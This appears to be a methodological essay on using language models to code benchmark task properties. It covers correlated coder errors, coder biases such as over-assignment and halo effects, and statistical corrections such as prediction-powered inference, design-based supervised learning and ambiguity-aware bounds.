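A researcher who trusts these labels will conclude that novelty lowers the success rate by about 15 percentage points. The difference is highly significant and would be more so with a larger benchmark. Yet the labels are correct for 89% of tasks, and their alpha against the truth is about 0.77.

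If the coder had spread the same number of false positives evenly over solved and failed tasks, alpha would be the same, but both groups would have a success rate of 50%. A higher alpha doesn't rule out a false gap either. If the coder wrongly marked as novel 20% of the failed tasks that weren't novel and none of the solved ones, alpha would be 0.84, which meets Krippendorff's standard, but the false gap would still be 15 points.

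A coder can make such errors without seeing any results. For example, AI systems may fail a task with vague instructions because the goal is unclear, and a coder may call the same task novel because it doesn't resemble any standard exercise.

### Why several models are not several independent coders

Adding models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each mislabel 15% of tasks on a yes-or-no property. If their errors are independent, any two of them agree on about 75% of tasks, and a majority vote is wrong on only 6%. Now suppose all three mislabel the same 10% of tasks, and only their remaining errors are independent. Each model still mislabels 15% of tasks, but any two now agree on 91%. The majority vote is wrong on 11%, so the combined labels are worse despite the higher agreement. Adding more models that share these errors cannot bring the majority's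 error rate below 10%.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions that both got wrong. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so including correct answers would have obscured the shared errors.

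| Leaderboard | Pairs gave the same wrong answer | Expected if they chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 42% | 13% |

Nearly all pairs of models shared errors more often than random choice would predict. Random choice is a low baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also make models that are actually right seem to share an error.

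Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points. For two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions both get wrong. Switching to an equally strong model from another developer may therefore remove less shared error than a researcher would hope. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

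A third dataset is closer to coding. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 résumé-job pairs by the same criteria. They subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated these differences between models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, since a person who underrates a résumé makes every model appear to overrate it.

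None of these tests involved novelty or ease of checking, so their figures do not directly apply to those properties. Also, a yes-or-no property has only one wrong label for each task, so two coders who both mislabel a task always agree. The researcher therefore needs a sample with good human labels to measure how often the models mislabel the same tasks.

### Which biases to look for

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that score essays, lists errors long documented in human raters, such as scoring too leniently, avoiding extreme scores and letting a judgement of one quality influence the score for another. Model coders may make similar errors, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

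| Possible bias | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Assigning a label or high level too readily | Demonstrated for a task property |
| Avoiding the ends of a scale | Demonstrated for estimates of difficulty and time |
| Underestimating how hard tasks are for people | Demonstrated for exam questions |
| Judging difficulty by the model's own ability | Plausible, with mixed evidence |
| Letting one property colour another | Demonstrated for ratings of summaries, plausible for tasks |
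| Treating length as difficulty | Plausible |
| Relying on a benchmark's reputation | Plausible |

The clearest example of over-assignment comes from coding with ADeLe's codebook. *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to code questions from nine datasets about time and dates, then repeated the coding with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. GPT-4o's average was higher than Gemini's on 17 of the 18 scales, although some differences were tiny. The table shows four of the scales.

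| Scale | GPT-4o average | Gemini average | Exact match | Ordinal alpha | r_WG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | 1.96 | 0.36 | 27% | −0.23 | 0.66 |
| Atypicality | 2.19 | 1.67 | 37% | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.25 | 1.17 | 63% | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Verbal expression | 1.11 | 1.11 | 62% | −0.01 | 0.96 |

Gemini and GPT-4o applied different rules when rating everyday knowledge. Gemini rated what a solver must already know, so a question that supplied the necessary facts got a low rating. GPT-4o apparently rated how specialised the topic was, and gave high ratings to questions about medieval history or German political parties. The codebook explicitly excludes specialised academic knowledge from this scale, which supports Gemini's rule.

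GPT-4o had agreed well with the human consensus on everyday knowledge in the original ADeLe check, with an r_WG of 0.83. But that check used 50 questions per scale from a collection of 63 tasks, so it could easily miss a misreading that mainly affected one family of questions. Five of the nine datasets were already part of ADeLe.

The choice of coder changed some of the findings. Abbood and colleagues trained models on questions about time and used the labels to see which abilities improved. Quantitative and logical reasoning barely improved with either set of labels. But with Gemini's labels, an apparent gain in verbal comprehension disappeared, and the largest gains were mostly in social science knowledge instead of everyday knowledge.

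Comparing averages is not enough to detect disagreement between models. For verbal expression, the two averages are identical, but an alpha of about zero means the models did not agree on which questions demanded more of it.

A coder that avoids the ends of a scale makes tasks look more alike than they are. Claude did this when it estimated times for software tickets. If a coder rates every level 5 task as a 4, a researcher looking for level 5 tasks will find none.

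### One property colouring another

A halo effect occurs when an overall impression influences the judgement of separate qualities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes how to test a model for it. The researcher asks the model to rate one attribute, then asks again after describing an unrelated attribute favourably or unfavourably. The model shows a halo effect if a favourable description raises the rating or an unfavourable one lowers it.

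Earlier labels can also influence later ones when a model codes several properties in one response, because it reads the labels it has already written before producing the next. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had models score summaries on four qualities at once and varied the position of coherence among them. GPT-3.5's coherence scores agreed less with experts' scores when coherence came later in the response. GPT-3.5 is an old model and summaries are not tasks, but a prompt that requests 29 factors, like the one in the LessWrong study, creates many opportunities for this influence.

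Zhou and colleagues avoided this by coding one property per prompt. That does not rule out a halo effect, because a question that looks hard overall might still get high ratings on every scale. In ADeLe, the scale for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction correlated above 0.8 with two others. Zhou and colleagues note that such correlations depend on their choice of benchmarks, and hard questions may really demand several abilities at once. To separate these explanations, a researcher can compare the correlations in the model's labels with those in human labels for the same tasks. If novelty and creativity correlate at 0.9 in the model's labels but 0.5 in the human labels, the model is probably not distinguishing them well.

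### Length and reputation

Long tasks are often harder, so a coder can get many labels right by relying on length. On the search tasks that GPT-4 coded, word count alone reproduced most of the undisputed human labels. Models also reported more features that weren't there when descriptions of rituals were longer. These results make it plausible that models mistake length for difficulty when they code tasks, but don't show that they do.

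Zhou and colleagues point out that ten easy additions in one exercise are harder to get entirely right than a single addition, but require the same level of quantitative reasoning. ADeLe therefore has a separate scale for volume. To test a coder, a researcher can give it both exercises, or the same task with and without irrelevant text, and check that only the volume label changes.

The closest evidence on the effect of reputation comes from assessments of business models. Camuffo and colleagues asked a language model to make these assessments and added a sentence saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed the idea. The famous names shifted the assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points. A benchmark's name could have a similar effect, especially one like Humanity's Last Exam, whose name suggests that it is hard. Even without the name, a coder may recognise a famous question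 and recall that AI systems used to fail it.

### How well models estimate difficulty for people

Some task properties, such as ADeLe's levels and completion time, depend on what people can do. Exam questions are a good test of how well a model judges this, because thousands of students have already answered them.

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models' estimates of question difficulty with difficulty measured from real students. The more than 4,000 questions came from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and the SAT. The models saw the correct answers when making their estimates.

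| Spearman correlation with student difficulty | Medical exam | English reading | SAT reading and writing | SAT mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 21 models | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

GPT-4.1 had the highest average correlation, 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 averaged 0.34. The more advanced models' estimates were bunched together and too low, and the weak correlations show that the models also put many questions in the wrong order.

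The models' estimates correlated more strongly with each other than with the students' results, so a second or third model could have seemed to confirm the first model's estimates. Combining the best models raised the correlation with students' results from 0.56 to 0.66 for SAT mathematics, but did not help with the medical exam. The 0.66 is optimistic because Li and colleagues added the models in order of how well they had done on those same questions.

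*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found a similar pattern on another reading and writing test. GPT-4.1 did best, with a weighted kappa of 0.58, but all the language models had trouble identifying hard questions. The newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty.

One explanation is that a capable model judges difficulty by its own ability. More than 90% of the models could solve 70% of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, so their own ability would be a poor guide to what students find hard. Relying on it would also explain why the newer models' estimates were too low. In the study by Abbood and colleagues, Gemini, the stronger model, gave lower ratings than GPT-4o on nearly every scale. This is consistent with the explanation, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

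Other evidence fits less well. If a model called questions difficult because it could not solve them, its estimates should predict its own mistakes. Li and colleagues found that they barely did, with an average AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-5 did somewhat better at 0.67. Li and colleagues interpret this as a lack of self-knowledge, but the models had estimated difficulty for students rather than for themselves. A model could estimate difficulty for students perfectly and still make its own mistakes on different questions. The low estimates are well established, but it is still unclear what causes them, and seeing the correct answer may have contributed.

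Telling a model to imagine a weak, average or strong student gave inconsistent results. Averaging the estimates from the different prompts helped more, raising GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues think this worked because averaging reduced random variation, not because the model imitated students well. A researcher who needs to know how hard questions are for people should use recorded results where they exist, and otherwise test the model's estimates on similar questions that people have answered.

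### When the coder is one of the tested systems

In ADeLe, the same version of GPT-4o coded the questions, helped decide which were good enough to keep, answered them as one of the 15 tested systems, and graded answers together with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its answers also affected which questions stayed in the collection. At one stage, Zhou and colleagues removed about 12% of the questions because the two graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered them correctly.

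This overlap could produce differential error. A confusing question may lead GPT-4o to assign a high reasoning level when coding it and to answer it wrongly when taking the test. The label would then predict failure partly because the same confusion caused both. GPT-4o may also overlook a trap, rate the question as easy, and then fall for the trap, which would make the labels look less predictive than they should. The same effects would occur with other systems that share GPT-4o's weaknesses.

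The 2026 supplement by Zhou and colleagues contains a faint sign of such a link, in that GPT-4o's successes are the easiest to predict from its own labels. Without atypicality, volume and guessability, the classifier's AUROC is 0.871 for GPT-4o and 0.859 for Llama-3.1-405B, the next best. But the lead is small and could have another cause, since removing questions on which GPT-4o's answers were hard to grade would make its remaining grades cleaner and therefore easier to predict. A better test would be whether the lead disappears when DeepSeek-V3 supplies the labels.

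The LessWrong study used GPT-5.4 only as the coder, but two of the four systems it tested, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, are close relatives of GPT-5.4. Analysing these two separately from the two Claude models would show whether GPT-5.4's labels are more closely related to the failures of models from its own family.

The problem is worse when the property concerns AI models themselves. To code `close_to_training_distribution`, GPT-5.4 had to judge whether a task resembled a leading model's training data, which it could not inspect. It may have called a task familiar because it found the task easy to solve. If so, the label is a prediction of success, and using it to explain success would be circular.

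ADeLe's atypicality scale is safer because it is based on how likely a question is to have appeared in sources such as textbooks, tests and the internet. This likelihood is still hard to judge from the question alone, and GPT-4o and Gemini gave the same rating only 37% of the time. A researcher can replace part of this judgement with facts, such as whether the task and its solution were public before a system's training cutoff, or whether a web search finds a near-copy. For systems with open training data, a program can search that data for copies.

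### Checks that can reveal systematic error

The researcher should first read the confusion table for each property, which sets the human labels against the model's, for signs that the model assigns a label too readily, avoids the top level or confuses two categories. With several model coders, the researcher should also compare how often each one uses every label. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), for example, seven models from several developers applied the same codebook to 186 research claims, and the paper reports each model's average ratings alongside alpha. These averages would reveal a model that always rates higher than the others, but not an error common to all seven.

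The researcher should then calculate error rates separately for each family of tasks. A model may label short questions well and repository-sized software tasks badly, and a pooled error rate would hide this if most of the sample is short questions. Each family that matters to the conclusions needs enough human-labelled tasks to estimate its error rate.

The most direct check for the false finding in the worked example is to compare the coder's error rates on solved and failed tasks. A random sample of 100 tasks would include about 35 solved and 35 failed tasks that are not novel, and the coder would wrongly label roughly 2 of the solved and 9 of the failed ones as novel. That difference could be chance. With a sample of 150 solved and 150 failed tasks, the expected numbers would be about 5 and 26, which would be hard to attribute to chance. The human coders must not know which tasks the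 systems solved, or their labels could have the same bias. The researcher should also look for novel tasks that the coder missed, since missing them mainly among solved tasks would create a false effect too.

Another inexpensive test is to have a model from a different developer label the same tasks, then have people review those on which the two models disagree. If several models are available, the best second coder is an accurate one whose mistakes on the human-labelled sample overlap least with the first model's, regardless of who developed it.

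Finally, researchers should give the coder only the information it needs. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), a model applied the ADeLe codebook to questions and their scoring rules without access to any AI system's answers. Researchers should also remove benchmark names, leaderboard scores and comments about which systems failed, including any in file names or documentation. A model may still recognise a famous task without its name, so it is worth coding a sample three times, once with the real benchmark name, once with no name and once with the name of a much easier or harder benchmark. If the labels change more than they do between reruns with the same name, the name is influencing them.

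When error rates differ between solved and failed tasks, a good overall alpha does not justify comparing the two groups. The researcher should read the false positives to see what they have in common, then revise the codebook or use the measured error rates to correct the analysis.

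## Using imperfect labels in an analysis

Some labels will be wrong even after careful checking, so the analysis has to allow for errors. Errors unrelated to whether AI systems solve a task usually make a real effect look smaller than it is, and a simple formula shows by how much.

### How random errors shrink an effect

Suppose AI systems solve 40% of the tasks that need a novel idea and 60% of the others, a gap of 20 percentage points. A model coder has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it marks 80% of the tasks that need a novel idea, and a specificity of 80%, meaning that it leaves 80% of the others unmarked. It is as likely to mislabel a solved task as a failed one.

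Suppose 500 of 1,000 tasks are novel, and the success rate is 40% on the novel tasks and 60% on the others. If the coder marks 400 of the novel tasks and 100 of the others as novel, the marked tasks have a success rate of 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%, and the unmarked ones have a success rate of 56%. The labeling errors shrink the gap from 20 points to 12.

If only 100 of the 1,000 tasks are novel, the same coder correctly marks 80 of them as novel and wrongly marks 180 others. Most of the marked tasks are now false positives, so their success rate is 53.8%, compared with 59.5% for the unmarked tasks, a gap of only 5.6 points.

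The general formula uses two shares. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of marked tasks that really have the property, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unmarked tasks that really lack it. If p₁ is the success rate of tasks with the property and p₀ is the success rate of tasks without it, then

success rate of marked tasks = PPV × p₁ + (1 − PPV) × p₀

success rate of unmarked tasks = (1 − NPV) × p₁ + NPV × p₀

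Subtracting the second line from the first gives

observed gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × true gap

The factor is 0.80 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.60 when half the tasks are novel, and 0.308 + 0.973 − 1 = 0.281 when a tenth are.

For a rare property, reducing false positives helps far more than finding the last few missed cases. In the second example, raising specificity from 80% to 95% would increase the observed gap from 5.6 to 12.3 points, while raising sensitivity by the same amount would increase it only to 6.8 points.

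Random errors can also create false effects when an analysis includes several properties at once. Suppose novelty lowers success, length has no effect, and novel tasks tend to be long. With perfect labels, a researcher who compares tasks of equal novelty will find that length doesn't matter. But if labeling errors put some novel tasks in the "not novel" group, those tasks will be mostly long and will fail more often than the rest of the group, so length will appear to lower success.

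### Reading a null result

A shrunken effect is harder to detect. The next table assumes a benchmark of 230 tasks, about as many as METR uses, and the same success rates of 40% and 60%. The last column gives the approximate chance that an ordinary test finds a significant difference.

| Tasks that are novel | Labels | Expected gap | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Perfect | 20 points | 87% |
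| 50% | 80% sensitivity and specificity | 12 points | 45% |
| 10% | Perfect | 20 points | 46% |
| 10% | 80% sensitivity and specificity | 5.6 points | 12% |

In the last row, a researcher would miss a large effect about seven times out of eight. This is another reason to be cautious about the GPT-5.4 study's null result, especially for rare properties.

A researcher who knows the PPV and NPV can correct the observed gap by dividing it by the factor, but this doesn't make the result more precise. In the last row, a typical estimate would be 5.6 points, with a 95% interval from about −9 to 20. Dividing by 0.281 gives 20 points, with an interval from −32 to 72. The null result is best reported with this corrected interval, which shows that the data hardly limit the size of the effect. The interval is still a little too narrow, because the PPV and NPV are also estimates.

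The PPV and NPV have to come from the benchmark being analysed, because they depend on how common the property is. The correction also fails if the coder makes more mistakes on failed tasks than on solved ones.

### Noise in human completion times

Labels from people contain random errors too. In a March 2026 note, METR examined the human times used to calculate its time horizons. Each time was either measured while a person worked or estimated by a researcher, and none came from a language model.

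The note estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts were within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are especially likely to be too long. If a task recorded at 16 hours really takes 8, a system that solves the task will seem more capable than it is.

This matters most for the strongest systems, whose time horizons are near the upper end of METR's tasks. The note estimates the effect in two ways. Capping every task at 8 hours lowered recent systems' 50% time horizons by 10 to 15%. The second method, SIMEX, adds extra noise to the times, records how the time horizon changes, and extrapolates back to what it would be without noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, SIMEX lowered the 50% time horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. It raised the 80% time horizon by 9%, because noise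 tends to lower that figure.

These corrections are very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise to the times as they already contained, the effect on Opus 4.6's time horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase. The note's rough estimate for the best systems is a 30% reduction, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible. It describes the choice of tasks as a larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

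SIMEX would be less suitable for a language model's time estimates. It assumes random noise of a known size, whereas Claude's estimates for software tickets were systematically too long for short tasks and too short for long ones.

### Correcting a result with trusted labels

Two related methods can remove the effect of labelling errors even when the errors depend on the outcome. Both combine a model's labels for every task with trusted human labels for a random sample.

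The simpler one is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

1. The model labels every task.
2. The researcher draws a random sample, and experts label it without seeing the model's labels or which tasks the systems solved.
3. The researcher measures the model's average error in the sample.
4. The researcher subtracts that error from the result based on the model's labels.
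5. The confidence interval allows for the uncertainty in both the result and the correction.

This example repeats the earlier one, in which a coder wrongly marked many failed tasks as novel and created a false gap of 15 points, but with 10,000 tasks instead of 1,000. The experts label 200 solved and 200 failed tasks, and the coder's error rates in this sample happen to match its true error rates.

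| | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Marked as novel by the model | 1,675 | 2,375 |
| Wrongly marked in the sample of 200 | 7 | 35 |
| Estimated number wrongly marked overall | 175 | 875 |
| Corrected number of novel tasks | 1,500 | 1,500 |

After the correction, the success rate is 50% both for novel tasks and for the others, so the false gap is gone. (If the model had also missed some novel tasks in the sample, the researcher would add the estimated number back.)

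A real sample would not match so neatly. The corrected gap would have a 95% interval of about 7 points either way, compared with about 11 points using only the 400 expert labels. Without the model's labels, experts would have to label roughly 900 tasks to narrow the interval to 7 points either way.

Design-based supervised learning is more flexible. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed it for social scientists who label documents with language models. The researcher may sample some kinds of task more heavily than others, as long as every task has a known chance of selection above zero. The steps are:

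1. The model labels every task.
2. The researcher sets each task's chance of selection, π, and draws the sample for the experts.
3. A second, statistical model learns to predict the expert label from the language model's label and other information about the task. The researcher splits the tasks into groups and makes the predictions for each group with a model trained on the others, which prevents overfitting.
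4. Each task gets a corrected label: the prediction, plus (expert label − prediction) / π if the task is in the sample.
5. The researcher uses the corrected labels in the analysis.

Individual corrected labels can look strange. Suppose the prediction for a task is 0.6 and the task has a 4% chance of being selected for expert labeling. If it isn't selected, its corrected label is 0.6. If it is selected and the expert calls it novel (a label of 1), its corrected label is 0.6 + 0.4 / 0.04 = 10.6. The average over possible samples is 0.96 × 0.6 + 0.04 × 10.6 = 1, which is the expert's label. This holds however poor the prediction is, though a better prediction makes the result more precise.

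In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Using corrected labels fixed this, and the correction method also gave low bias and reliable intervals on 18 real datasets.

Egami and colleagues designed the method for labels that serve as the outcome of an analysis, such as whether a post contains hate speech. A study of task properties usually uses the label to explain success instead. This difference is easy to handle when comparing the success rates of novel and other tasks. Adding up the corrected labels of the solved tasks estimates how many of them are novel, and doing the same for the failed tasks gives the other count needed. Putting corrected labels into a standard regression as an explanatory variable would be a mistake, because their extreme values would add a great deal of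 noise.

### Why the sample must be random and the labels trusted

Both methods use the errors in the sample to estimate the errors in the rest of the benchmark, which works only if the sample is representative. If experts choose tasks they find easy to code, they will probably find few errors, and the correction will be too small. A sample of tasks on which several models disagree will contain too many errors, unless the researcher also samples the other tasks and weights each group correctly. Pilot tasks are unsuitable here, as they are for measuring reliability. The corrected result doesn't cover tasks that are too hard for the experts to code.

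The methods also treat the expert labels as correct. The correction therefore leaves in place any mistake that the experts and the model share, and adds to the result any mistake that only the experts make.

Correcting the labels mainly requires experts' time. At the pace of the ADeLe coders, one person would need four to eight hours to produce 400 labels for one property, and much longer for long software tasks. Labeling 25 properties would take each coder at least 100 hours, so it makes sense to correct only the properties that matter most. For a benchmark of 230 tasks, it is simpler to have people code those properties on every task.

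### When people disagree about the truth

Experts can usually settle a disagreement caused by a mistake. But if the codebook allows both labels, a majority vote only picks one defensible interpretation over another, and the corrected result will look more certain than it should.

For such cases, Nakamura, Tan and Yean propose "ambiguity-aware bounds" in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. The method gives the range of results that all the defensible labels allow:

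1. After finalising the codebook, people read a random sample of tasks. They mark a task as ambiguous if they can't rule out a second label, and otherwise give it the correct one.
2. Several models label every task, and the researcher provisionally treats tasks as ambiguous if the models disagree about them.
3. The researcher uses the sample to correct the provisional labels and ambiguity marks, in the same way as in design-based supervised learning.
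4. The researcher calculates the result twice, giving the ambiguous tasks whichever labels make it as low as possible and then as high as possible.

Suppose people have read all 100 tasks in a small benchmark, so steps 2 and 3 are unnecessary.

| | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly novel | 20 | 8 |
| Clearly not novel | 70 | 42 |
| Ambiguous | 10 | 5 |

Among the clear tasks, the success rate is 40% for novel tasks and 60% for the others, a gap of 20 points. To make the gap as small as possible, the researcher labels the five solved ambiguous tasks as novel and the five failed ones as not novel. The success rates are then 13/25 = 52% and 42/75 = 56%, a gap of 4 points. The opposite labels give 8/25 = 32% and 47/75 = 63%, a gap of 31 points.

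With a tenth of the tasks ambiguous, a 20-point gap in success could be anywhere from 4 to 31 points, before accounting for sampling error. Novelty lowers success under every defensible labelling of these tasks, but the size of the effect depends on how the codebook's rules label the ambiguous ones.

The method assumes that people recognise ambiguous tasks. Missing some makes the range too narrow, while marking too many only makes it wider than necessary, so Nakamura, Tan and Yean advise marking a task whenever there is doubt. The range is also deliberately pessimistic, because it allows for the unlikely case that every solved ambiguous task is novel and every failed one is not.

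The three researchers tried the method on 4,525 passages from United Nations speeches, to see which countries present climate change as a security issue. All three read a random sample of 200 and ended up classifying 24 as ambiguous. Design-based supervised learning, with the majority human label as the truth, gave fairly precise estimates. The bounds were much wider, and an estimated effect could even change sign depending on how the ambiguous passages were labeled.

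Researchers can also pick one of the human labels at random for each task, repeat the analysis many times, and combine the results. Nakamura, Tan and Yean consider this reasonable if there is a right answer and the researcher is unsure which coder gave it. If both labels are defensible, however, the result is an average over different definitions of the property, and its meaning depends on how many coders favoured each definition.

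### Is it enough that the labels predict success?

Some researchers may argue that these corrections are unnecessary if the labels predict which new tasks AI systems will solve. ADeLe is the best test of this argument. Zhou and colleagues compared predictions based on GPT-4o's labels with predictions from two methods that use only the text of the question. One represents a question by the average of its word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that capture how words are used. The other is a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which they trained to predict success. Their supplement adds several weaker sets of labels. The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 systems, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

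| Basis for the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 labels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The six most useful labels | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and guessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of general difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| All labels, with a small Llama model as the coder | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

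The labels contain useful information. On familiar tasks, they do no better than the trained Llama model, but they increasingly outperform it as tasks become less familiar. Word embeddings do no better than guessing on new benchmarks, which suggests that they had mostly learned to recognise particular benchmarks. Probabilities predicted from the labels are also more accurate than those from either text-based method.

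The advantage is smaller for stronger systems. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15, the labels scored 0.71 on new benchmarks and the trained Llama model scored 0.70. Today's systems are far stronger than o1, so the labels may not have the same advantage for them. Both text-based methods are also fairly weak baselines by current standards.

This kind of test is the right one if the aim is only to predict success, for instance to decide which system should handle a request. The labels don't have to measure what their names suggest, as long as they still predict success on new benchmarks. But a researcher who wants to say that systems fail because a task demands logical reasoning needs the label to measure logical reasoning, and predictive power does not establish that it does.

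If we swapped the names of two labels, such as "logical reasoning" and "social cognition", the explanation of why systems fail would change, but the classifier's predictions and AUROC would stay the same because it uses only the numbers in each column.

The results in the table show other ways in which labels can predict success without being valid:

- On new benchmarks, a single rating of general difficulty achieves about four fifths of the improvement over guessing that all 19 labels achieve.
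- Six labels do almost as well as all 19. The other 13 could contain many errors without much effect on the overall score.
- The small Llama coder agreed noticeably less with the human consensus than GPT-4o did, with an average r_WG of 0.74 instead of 0.86. Its labels still predicted success nearly as well.
- Atypicality, volume and guessability reach 0.74 on familiar tasks, although none of them measures a specific ability or field of knowledge. Part of the predictive power therefore comes from the format of the questions, such as the number of answer options.

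Measuring how much a label contributes to the predictions doesn't show whether the label measures the property it is named after. Zhou and colleagues shuffled one label at a time and recorded how much the predictions got worse. The most important label was "calibrating knowns and unknowns", the demand to recognise what one does and doesn't know. Systems may fail because they misjudge their own knowledge, or GPT-4o may give high ratings on this scale to any question that looks hard.

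A valid label can also fail to predict anything. For example, a coder may record internet access perfectly on a benchmark where no task requires the internet. Dropping this accurate label because it doesn't improve predictions would also discard the finding that internet access doesn't matter on that benchmark.

Better evidence comes from predictions that could not be made from a general difficulty rating. Zhou and colleagues used the labels to estimate each system's ability on every scale. Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size, whereas scores for logical and quantitative reasoning were higher in systems trained to reason at length. We would expect this pattern if the labels separate knowledge from reasoning.

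Even this pattern could come from a label that only detects mathematical questions, because training models to reason at length helps a lot with mathematics. To rule this out, a researcher could write pairs of questions that match in topic, vocabulary and length but differ in how many steps of inference they require. A valid reasoning label should be higher for the question that requires more steps, while the knowledge labels should be the same for both.
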